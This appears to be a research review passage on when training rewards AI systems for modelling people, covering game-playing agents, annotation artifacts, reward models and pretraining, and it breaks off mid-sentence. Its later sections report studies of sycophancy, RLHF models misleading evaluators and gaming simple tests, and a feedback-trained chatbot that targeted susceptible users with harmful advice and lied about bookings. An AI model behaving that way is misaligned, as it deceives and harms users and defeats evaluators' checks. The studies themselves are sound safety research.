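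Suppose these variables are what a customer believes about a product and what she says about it. As long as customers are sincere, a system can pursue any number of sales goals without distinguishing between the two. If training also includes people who bluff, or who are too polite to complain, what customers say no longer always matches what they believe, and it helps to know that belief drives the purchase. On this reading, which again goes beyond the theorems, variety in goals matters less for general human modelling than variety in the conditions under which people act.

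Adding evaluators may not by itself have the same effect. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state. Nayebi derives a similar result, with a minimum performance loss for agents that fail to make the distinction.

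Suppose half the evaluators are specialists and half are laypeople. Specialists approve technical answers 80% of the time and plain ones 20%, and laypeople do the reverse. A system that cannot tell the groups apart gets 50% approval whatever it does. It can get 80% by remembering only whether each evaluator is a specialist or a layperson. Neither theorem requires the system to understand why the groups differ. If both groups like some answer nearly as well as their favourite, the argument of Yamin and colleagues no longer applies, because their proof requires that no action be good in both environments.

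### Which facts about an evaluator are worth observing

In 2021, Tom Everitt and several co-authors described a test for single facts of this kind. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decision, the facts that affect the outcome, and the reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system observes that fact before it chooses. A fact has value of information if observing it would let the best possible policy earn more reward.

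For example, suppose a system must choose between a careful derivation and a confident guess, and half of all reviewers check the working. To use invented figures, reviewers who check approve the derivation 90% of the time and the guess 30%, while those who don't check approve the derivation 70% of the time and the guess 80%. A system that can't tell who will check gets the most approval by always giving the derivation, which averages 80%. A system that can tell does 5 points better, averaging 85%, by giving the derivation to reviewers who check and the guess to those who don't.

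Now suppose that reviewers who don't check approve the derivation 85% of the time. The derivation is then always the better choice, so knowing the reviewer's habit doesn't help the system choose. It still helps predict approval, which is 90% for reviewers who check and 85% for those who don't. A system trained to predict verdicts would therefore have an incentive to learn the habit, while a system trained only to win approval would not. Similarly, equilibrium play in some games protects a player without requiring a model of the particular opponent.

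The diagram can sometimes settle the question without any numbers. If a simulator scores transistor designs, no path leads from an engineer's habits to the score, so those habits cannot be worth observing. If the engineer gives the score, there is a path, but what the system already observes can still block it, for instance when the instructions state the engineer's only relevant preference.

The test considers one fact and one decision at a time, so it does not measure how widely a fact is useful. One could extend it by counting the decisions for which each fact has value. The more facts about people that have value across many decisions, the more training would reward a general human model.

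### The problem of measuring the incentive

These calculations work when the relevant facts vary within the data. Researchers can then compare labellers, or reveal and hide their identities, as Geva and colleagues did with author tags. The calculations are harder to apply to facts that hold for everyone. If all human raters preferred longer answers, a system would gain from learning this whenever length decided a comparison, but the conditional mutual information would be zero because a fact that never varies leaves no uncertainty to reduce.

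Assigning a number to such a fact requires treating it as something that could have been different. Harwood and colleagues can do this for environments because they define the full set of possible environments and make them equally likely. Nobody has an equivalent set of possible versions of humanity. In practice, measuring this kind of mutual information directly would mean running the whole training process many times, in worlds where humans are different, according to a comment on Paul Christiano's 2021 post about hiding information about humans from AI systems.

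The comment considers using a second system to look for facts about humans in the first system's internal activity. This works only if the second system doesn't already contain those facts. If its developers train it to answer questions about humans, it may learn the answers itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the first system. If they limit its time or computing power to prevent this, it may miss information that the first system stores in a form that is hard to read.

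Artificial evaluators avoid part of the difficulty. Experimenters could write many programs with different patterns of approval, train a system against each, and measure how much the trained systems reveal about those patterns. The measurement would be valid for the programs, but it would apply to people only if the programs differed in the ways that human nature could have differed.

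## Experiments with games: opponents, partners and negotiators

Games allow cleaner experiments than human ratings do. Researchers can keep the rules fixed, change the other player, and measure how many points an AI gains by knowing something about that player. The gain depends heavily on whether the other player is an opponent or a partner.

### Opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against anyone, because wins, losses and draws are equally likely whatever the opponent does. This is the equilibrium strategy, which means that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching.

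Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper beats rock, loses to scissors and draws with paper, so its average per round is

1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25

Equilibrium play still earns 0, so the incentive to model this opponent is 0.25 per round. The model needs to contain only one fact, that this player favours rock.

Using that fact is risky because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. If the opponent keeps the old habit with probability p and otherwise always plays scissors, playing paper earns 0.25p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Equilibrium play gives up the possible gain but doesn't require an estimate of p.

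*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) explains why this matters for self-play. In two-player zero-sum games, sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and in a balanced game a player at equilibrium does not lose on average against any opponent, so human data is unnecessary in principle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. A neural network evaluates positions, a tree search uses these evaluations to look ahead, and the resulting self-play games become the next training data. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest, though some people disputed the match conditions.

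In most games, equilibrium play gains from an opponent's mistakes, though in rock-paper-scissors it does not. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this gain with a small game tree. A program that plans for the worst case picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, then gets 7 because the human makes a mistake the program had not predicted. Similarly, a superhuman chess engine already wins nearly every game against people, so a model of human mistakes can improve its results only slightly.

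### Predicting chess moves

Maia uses an AlphaZero-style network but learns from human moves instead of self-play. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained each of its nine versions on 12 million human games. In the rating band where it was most accurate, each version they list predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves. Stockfish predicted 33% to 41%, and Leela at most 46%.

Tree search, which is crucial to AlphaZero's strength, made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves. Showing Maia the previous six moves by each player improved its accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because those moves reveal a player's plan. Search did not reduce the accuracy of a later program, Allie, which scored 55.9% with search and 55.7% without it on the test set that Monroe and colleagues used. On the same positions, the original Maia scored 51.6% and Maia-3, about six years later, scored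 57.1%. No program should be expected to reach 100%, since the same person may play different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for ignoring this variability.

Maia picks up some documented human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared its moves with Leela's and found that Maia preferred captures and checks and made fewer moves on the edges of the board, as people do, but showed no special reluctance to retreat. Some biases have causes outside chess, or at least outside the position. For example, chess clubs teach rules of thumb that can lead players to overlook good moves. A network could learn which moves these players overlook without representing anything about teaching, and that knowledge would not help it predict what the same people overlook in a contract.

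Jiao and colleagues provide some evidence about what Maia-2's human model consists of. In 93.6% of the positions they selected, Maia-2's prediction for low-rated players failed to deal with at least one of their chess concepts that its prediction for high-rated players handled. When the researchers amplified internal features tied to the relevant concept, Maia-2 chose the best move 42.7% of the time in the lowest rating band, up from 14.4%. This suggests that Maia-2 imitates beginners largely by giving less weight to things it has detected on the board. The study tested only chess concepts, however, so it could not have revealed a more general idea of carelessness or haste.

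Modelling an individual player can take a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026) reports that fitting Maia to one person raises accuracy by 4 to 5 points but requires at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000 games, the unfitted Maia is often better. Maia4All, a newer method, needs far fewer games because it first matches a new player to similar players it has already learned.

### Partners

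When both players receive the same reward, a mistake by the program's partner lowers the program's score. In the cooperative version of Carroll and colleagues' game tree, the program chooses a branch that is worth 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1.

Even a partner who makes no mistakes can be hard to work with, because there are often several equally good ways to cooperate. Two people who meet in a corridor, for example, can both keep left or both keep right. Programs that train together may settle on conventions that no person would guess. In the card game Hanabi, some programs used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable.

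Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens included a ring-shaped one where cooks block each other unless they walk in the same direction.

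The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a network that imitates human play, then trained an agent to earn points with this imitator as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half to stand in for a human during testing. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. With the stand-in human, they struggled to match even the first imitator, while the agent trained with that imitator did much better.

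Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than self-play (p = .01). But the team had removed 41 games, including many in which the person got in the agent's way or just watched it. With those games restored, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The effect was also weaker than in simulation, and the team guesses that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

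The human model behind this advantage was very small. It took 64 numbers as input, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, and gave a probability for each of the six actions. It had no separate representation of what a cook believed or wanted. Training with this task-bound model was still enough to fix some conspicuous failures. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for someone to serve the soup while their human partner was filling the other pot. The agent trained with the human model learned to use both pots.

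### Variety in place of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitator behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with it might prepare an agent for more kinds of situation, whether or not the imitator resembles a person. They thought this unlikely. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) later showed that variety alone could achieve a great deal.

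The Fictitious Co-Play method starts by training 32 agents separately through self-play. Because each starts from different random settings, they can arrive at different conventions. The researchers saved three snapshots of each agent: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all the snapshots. In a study with 114 people, teams that included this agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or with an agent trained with a human imitator (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the imitator-trained agent (p = 0.047).

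Removing the less skilled snapshots cut average deliveries with a stand-in human from 10.6 to 4.7. The number of partners mattered less. With snapshots included, training with four partners gave 8.4 deliveries and training with 128 gave 10.8. Much of what an agent needed to know about people seems to have been that they may be slow or unskilled, and it could learn to handle this from half-trained programs.

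The human model used for comparison was fairly weak, though. Strouse and colleagues trained their imitators on about 12,000 time steps per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues had 18,000. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitators trained on the original Overcooked recordings did not cover the full range of human behaviour. So the study by Strouse and colleagues shows that varied artificial partners can be more useful than a poor imitation of people, but a better human model might still have helped. Strouse and colleagues point out that their agents are designed to collaborate on a single task, not to infer human preferences in general.

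Carroll and colleagues had suggested a different remedy, training one agent on many kitchens so that self-play would have to find more general ways of coordinating. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and co-authors found in 2025 that this helps self-play agents work with people. But it does not always remove arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested such agents in a simpler game, where two players score by meeting at either of two goals. The agents coped with new goal positions, but when the partner was also new, they earned only about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners.

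Zhang and colleagues trained that second agent, their own, on varied partners and varied environments together. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five other agents in two kitchens that it had never seen. It scored highest, again without training on human data.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a partner model inside the agent. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal activity whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, its classifications loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. The agent appeared to use this information. In one situation, it used the nearest pot when its partner was skilled. With a poorly trained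 partner, it walked to another pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

The agent tracked broad skill, not the intentions of a particular partner. The same test failed on an agent trained by self-play in many kitchens, which suggests that varied partners do more than varied settings to make an agent model its partner. But the self-play agent also wasn't trained to predict the next state, which could account for some of the difference.

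### Diplomacy without and with conversation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They all submit their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so it is hard to win without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have to signal through their moves.

An earlier self-play program called DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without human data. In the seven-player game, it did well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else. The seven-player game is still zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total, but some players can gain together at the expense of others, and the two-player guarantee no longer applies.

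Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent, Diplodocus, that keeps its model of the other players close to human play throughout self-play. A player in this scheme maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected reward from strategy π, τ is a strategy learned by imitating people, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing. To take invented figures, suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth 0.02 more. With λ at 0.1, the formula leads to B about 12% of the time. At 0.01 it is 45%, and at 0.001 nearly always. Diplodocus treats other players as a mixture of types with high and low λ, meaning that they follow human habits but are less likely to choose a habitual move if it is very bad. It uses a low λ to choose its own moves.

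The researchers organised 200 games, each with one program and six of the 62 human participants. An equal share of the points among the seven players would be about 14%.

| Agent | How people entered its training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% |
| BRBot | Practice against imitators of people | 23% |
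| DORA | Not at all | 13% |

With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, but the gap between these agents and DORA is large.

Bakhtin and colleagues started one program from a model trained to imitate humans, then trained it by ordinary self-play, and its moves drifted away from human ones. Against a mixed group of programs it scored 15%, slightly above DORA's 13% and well below Diplodocus's 28% to 29%. Christiano's reuse argument is that a small training signal could favour using an existing human model. In this case, the later training did not reward keeping the program's predictions human, and some of them stopped matching human play.

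These agents only had to predict orders. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) left negotiation for future work. Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), played the version with written messages. It inferred players' beliefs and intentions from conversation and wrote messages to further its own plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

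Negotiating with people also depends on the conventions of their language, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents that learn to communicate from scratch through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Negotiation also gives a program more to predict. Suppose Italy promises Austria not to attack Trieste. Austria has to judge whether Italy means it, and if Italy is lying, the lie works only if Austria believes it. Austria's belief affects its reply, where it moves its armies, and how it treats Italy after a betrayal. A program that tracks this belief can predict all three from it, which is a step towards general human modelling, even though every prediction is still about Diplomacy.

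It is hard to say how much of this the programs learned from the game itself, because Cicero started from a language model already trained on human text, as did newer work such as *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model for Diplomacy. The results for o3 in Moore and colleagues' persuasion experiments also suggest that doing well in conversation is weak evidence that a program understands the other person.

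### Criteria and small action spaces

The four candidate criteria are the content of the task, the range of inputs, feedback on the process, and an existing model to reuse. Games add a fifth, which is whether the best action depends on how the other player behaves. Making soup is no more about people than chess is, so the content of the task does not explain why knowing people's habits helps in a shared kitchen but hardly at all in chess. If aliens replaced the people, as in Garrabrant's thought experiment, an equilibrium strategy for chess would keep its guarantee, but a cook who had learned to walk clockwise would collide with aliens who walk anticlockwise.

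The experiments give some support to using the range of inputs as a criterion, provided the range includes different people as well as different settings. They offer no evidence about process feedback, because the training signal came from the games' rules or from recorded moves, and nobody judged the agents' reasoning.

These experiments also cannot show that narrow human models would be enough elsewhere. An Overcooked agent has six actions. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, and a Diplomacy player has an average of 26 valid orders for each unit, with many combinations. In Overcooked especially, very different states of mind lead to the same behaviour and call for the same response. A partner who stands still may be a beginner, a tired expert or someone curious to see what the agent will do. The agent can do little except cook the soup itself, so it gains almost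 nothing by telling these people apart. If it could talk, knowing why the partner had stopped would earn it points, because it might explain the controls to the beginner, suggest a break to the expert and ask the third person to start playing.

The studies also tested agents on the kind of game they had trained for. Zhang and colleagues' agent might estimate a person's skill well in Overcooked, but that would not show whether the estimate is useful when the same person plays a different game.

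## Experiments with human labels and ratings

In most of the game experiments, the rules determined the score, and people mattered only as opponents or partners. When people write a system's labels or rate its answers, they decide the score, so the system can raise its score by learning their habits, even if the task has nothing to do with people.

### Habits that annotators share

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three more: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that must be false. A system then has to classify each sentence as one of these three kinds.

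Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the premises. Without the premise, there should be no way to tell whether a sentence follows from it, so the classifier should have been right about a third of the time. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52% to 54% on MNLI, which was built the same way.

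The workers had taken shortcuts. To write a sentence that had to be true, they often made the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. For a false one, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example changed two dogs in a field to animals outdoors.

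The classifier's knowledge of people amounts to a list of words and phrases with their usual labels. More sophisticated systems seem to have relied on similar clues. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the classifier had got right without the premise, and 72.7% on the rest. Other datasets had the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and co-authors found that classifiers without the premise beat guessing the most frequent label on six of ten inference datasets. Such classifiers do poorly on the newer dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), but cleaning up an old dataset is difficult. For example, deleting every false sentence that contains "no" makes the word a sign that a sentence is not false.

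Hiding the premise can also reveal habits shared by all the workers, which comparing workers would miss. Any success the classifier still has must come from how people chose their sentences.

### Holding out whole annotators

Detecting habits peculiar to one worker requires a different test. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, so the same workers' items appear in both the training and the test data, and a model can score higher by learning those workers' habits. Geva and colleagues instead put all of a worker's items in either the training or the test data. In one version, they tested BERT on a single productive worker's items and trained it on everyone else's. In another, they held out groups of five workers who had each written few items. The drops of 12 to 23 points on OpenBookQA came from these groups. With a single worker held out, the results ranged from 13.5 points worse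 than a random split to 8.2 points better.

Accuracy can fall on new workers' questions because the system has learned the old workers' habits or because the new questions are harder. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a held-out worker's items into the training data and removed other items to keep its size constant. If the questions were only harder, a few more examples from the same worker should have made little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all the most productive workers. BERT could also identify the top CommonsenseQA workers from their questions, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.

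A drop of this kind is good evidence of task-bound human modelling, since what the system learned about the old workers was useful but failed with new ones. The check is imperfect because the moved items could also have taught BERT about a worker's favourite subjects. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because the system may have learned only the subject, or may have learned habits that the new workers share, such as writing "nobody" in false sentences.

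### How a bias enters a reward model

To fit a reward model, developers typically collect raters' choices between two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The model gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust it until the following formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. As the gap between the scores grows, the probability for the higher-scored response approaches 100%. The formula usually has no term for who the rater is, so the reward model learns what raters prefer on average.

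If two answers are equally good, but raters choose the one that agrees with an opinion in the prompt 56% of the time, the best fit gives that answer a score about 0.24 higher, which is ln(0.56/0.44). A bias towards long or confident answers affects the scores in the same way.

The next stage of training can make the bias much larger. Developers train the assistant to score well, usually with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, similar to the one that keeps Diplodocus close to human play. The best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant used to give the two answers equally often, the gap is about 0.24 and β is 0.1, it will give the agreeable answer about 92% of the time after training.

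Correctness raises the score only as far as raters notice it. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the score when raters can check an answer and 0.1 when they cannot, and agreeing with the rater adds an amount in between. A correct answer that disagrees with the rater then scores higher than a wrong one that agrees only when the rater can check it.

A bias of 6 points is realistic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a version of the formula in which the gap is a weighted sum of the features. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive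 features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The weighted sum predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). A short list of average tastes therefore roughly matched the reward model, although recognising which answer is more empathetic already takes considerable knowledge of people.

### Sycophancy

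Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Newer models have since replaced all five. The assistants judged an argument, poem or mathematical solution more favourably when users said they liked it or had written it. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users merely questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

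To see whether preference feedback was responsible, the researchers examined the reward model used to train Claude 2. For 266 misconceptions, they compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model preferred the persuasive answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful answer less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no beliefs of their own to defend. They probably could not tell that a well-written answer was false.

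Preference feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against the reward model, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 13 models from five families at successive stages of training. Before post-training, the training that follows pretraining, models hardly ever dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every post-trained model did. Some of the post-trained models were at the supervised fine-tuning stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the behaviour apparently does not depend on ratings.

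Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models defer because they give too much weight to claims in the conversation. If a model were weighing a claim against what it already believed, it should keep firm answers more often than loose ones. The finding fits better with a crude rule of adopting whatever the user proposes, unless the user's claim gets enough weight to override even a firm belief. Neither explanation requires a model of what would please this particular user.

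Researchers cannot easily distinguish between such explanations using only a model's answers. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the kinds were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. But this separation might reflect different kinds of pressure in the prompts rather than different views of the user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways without checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The older finding that assistants agree too readily still stands, but it is weak evidence that they have learned much about people.

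### Convincing raters without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference feedback makes wrong answers harder to detect. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with access to the story and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

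| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming experiment, the evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether a program was correct (0.49). The evaluators therefore had something in common besides accuracy, and a system could earn approval by learning it. In a pilot study, the evaluators had tended to write only a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. In examples they examined, incorrect programs from the trained model passed every test that an evaluator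 had written, though the model had not seen those tests in training. What the model had learned applied to new people, but only to how they check short programs.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the question-answering experiments. The reward models had never seen the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also truncated the stories given to the model in training, which made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward increase at the expense of correctness.

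Wen's defence was that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story, although those judges had other aids. Chandna and colleagues repeated neither the human study nor the programming experiment, in which roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. The measured increase in accepted wrong answers is real, but it is poor evidence of what ordinary preference feedback does. The two experiments together are more informative about the incentive. Training rewarded sounding right when the evaluator could not check the answer against the story, but being right was apparently the easiest way to earn more reward when the evaluator could check.

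### Behaviour that depends on the user

Most raters in these studies judged outputs from a model that had no information about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead studied feedback from the person in the conversation. They simulated the users with language models, since using real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. After each round, they trained the assistant towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

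In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or smoking. Susceptible users gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged the harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Notes at the start of each conversation described the user, for example as easily influenced or as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits and to advise everyone else properly. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

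Responding differently to different people is stronger evidence of modelling them than a uniform bias is. An assistant can write long answers to everyone without representing anything about its readers, but if it responds differently to two people with the same problem, it must have some information about them. Williams and colleagues compared the assistant's responses to copies of the same user with different character traits, which rules out the explanation that susceptible users just had different problems.

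Very little information can be enough for the assistant to target susceptible users. In a follow-up experiment, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target the susceptible users faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the assistant more careful at first. If so, its existing knowledge of people made that label harder to exploit for reward than an arbitrary one.

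Another version of the experiment comes closer to inference about a person. Both groups of users began with identical messages and no notes, so the assistant could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. If the groups are equal in size, its behaviour gives about 0.23 bits of information about a user's group, compared with 1 bit for perfect sorting. The assistant had learned to use the replies, but a few telltale phrases may have been enough.

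The harmful behaviour carried over to types of problem that were not in the assistant's training, and sometimes to quite different settings. For instance, an assistant trained to nudge users towards risky choices also lied about failed bookings. This shows that a tendency to exploit feedback can spread, but not that the assistant's model of a particular user did.

All this evidence comes from simulated users, whose weaknesses the experimenters wrote into the prompts. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this study, accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they regard feedback from paid annotators as importantly different.

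### Raters who disagree

Ordinary reward models give an answer one score, whoever reads it. A personalised reward model also takes information about the reader, which is close to what Geva and colleagues did when they gave BERT author tags. In a simple version, the score is

r(y, u) = w₁(u)·φ₁(y) + w₂(u)·φ₂(y) + …

where each φ is a feature of answer y, such as its length or frankness, and each w is how much user u values that feature. Someone who dislikes long answers has a negative weight for length.

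With the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues used, the model needs 23 weights for each person. Ten comparisons from a new user cannot determine them all, so the model has to use data from similar users, as Maia4All does with new chess players. The model is still task-bound, because it covers only people's tastes in answers. If someone has rated nothing, predicting their weights from how they write requires broader knowledge of people. For example, it would help if the model had learned that a person who apologises for every question may fear looking foolish, and so may want reassurance along with a correction.

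Developers can also try to remove disagreement by taking a majority vote. Sharma and colleagues mention combining more people's preferences as a possible remedy for sycophancy. Voting helps when errors are independent and most raters are right. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to about 32%. Voting therefore reduces the reward for learning one rater's quirks but can increase the reward for learning a blind spot that most raters share.

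### When ratings reward a broader model

Varied raters increase the reward for a broader model of people mainly when the system can tell the raters apart. Williams and colleagues point out that a system usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common across annotators. Training with varied raters it can't distinguish is like training with one average rater. A profile, a memory of past conversations or a revealing message gives the system information it can use to tailor its response to the rater, but the favourite-colour experiment shows that one reliable label makes deeper knowledge unnecessary. Training should reward a broader model when there are many weak cues whose meaning depends on the situation.

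Longer interaction provides more of these cues. In a version of the therapy experiment where the opening messages differed only subtly, the assistant struggled to distinguish the two groups from one message but had no trouble with two. A long conversation might also reward planning several turns ahead, such as winning a user's trust before giving advice. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to increase the harm, so they could not test this properly.

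When raters cannot check for some errors, a system can gain from knowing what they see and how they reason. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) cite a proof by Lang and co-authors that preference feedback can reward deception when people see only part of what a system does. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may do best by withholding some information if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it. Even such an assistant can therefore gain from a model of human error. One rule may be enough if every evaluator overlooks the same thing in the same kind of task, as with the simple tests for programs. The more kinds of work evaluators judge but cannot check, the more a system gains from knowing why people overlook things.

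These features often occur together in a personal assistant that remembers its users, talks with them for months and learns from their ratings of advice they cannot verify. When an annotator compares two short answers from an unknown model, the comparison provides little more information than what annotators prefer on average, and perhaps a kind of error they miss.

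## Evidence from models trained on human text

Before anyone rates an assistant's answers, pretraining rewards the model for predicting human writing. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

A model needs only grammar to predict that "The keys to the cabinet …" continues with "are", not "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys". It needs a fact to complete "The capital of Australia is …". "The Apollo astronauts took their photographs …" could continue with "on the Moon" or "in a studio", depending on what the writer believes. The continuation can also depend on what the writer wants. A landlord advertising a flat might call its kitchen "cosy", while a tenant asking for lower rent might call it "cramped".

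Suppose 5% of the people who write the Apollo sentence believe that NASA faked the landings. A model that cannot tell writers apart does best by giving "in" a probability of 5%, and its penalty each time "in" appears is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. If earlier text lets the model raise the probability to 80%, the penalty falls to 0.3 bits. Averaged over all writers, perfect knowledge of this belief would reduce the penalty on that word by only about 0.29 bits. But the belief also affects what the writer says about NASA, experts and the news, so a model that infers it once can use it to predict many later words.

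### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives this argument a general form. People have beliefs B and desires D, form an intention to communicate something, and write text that carries out the intention. A language model sees only the text. By the ordinary rules of probability, the best possible prediction of the next word is

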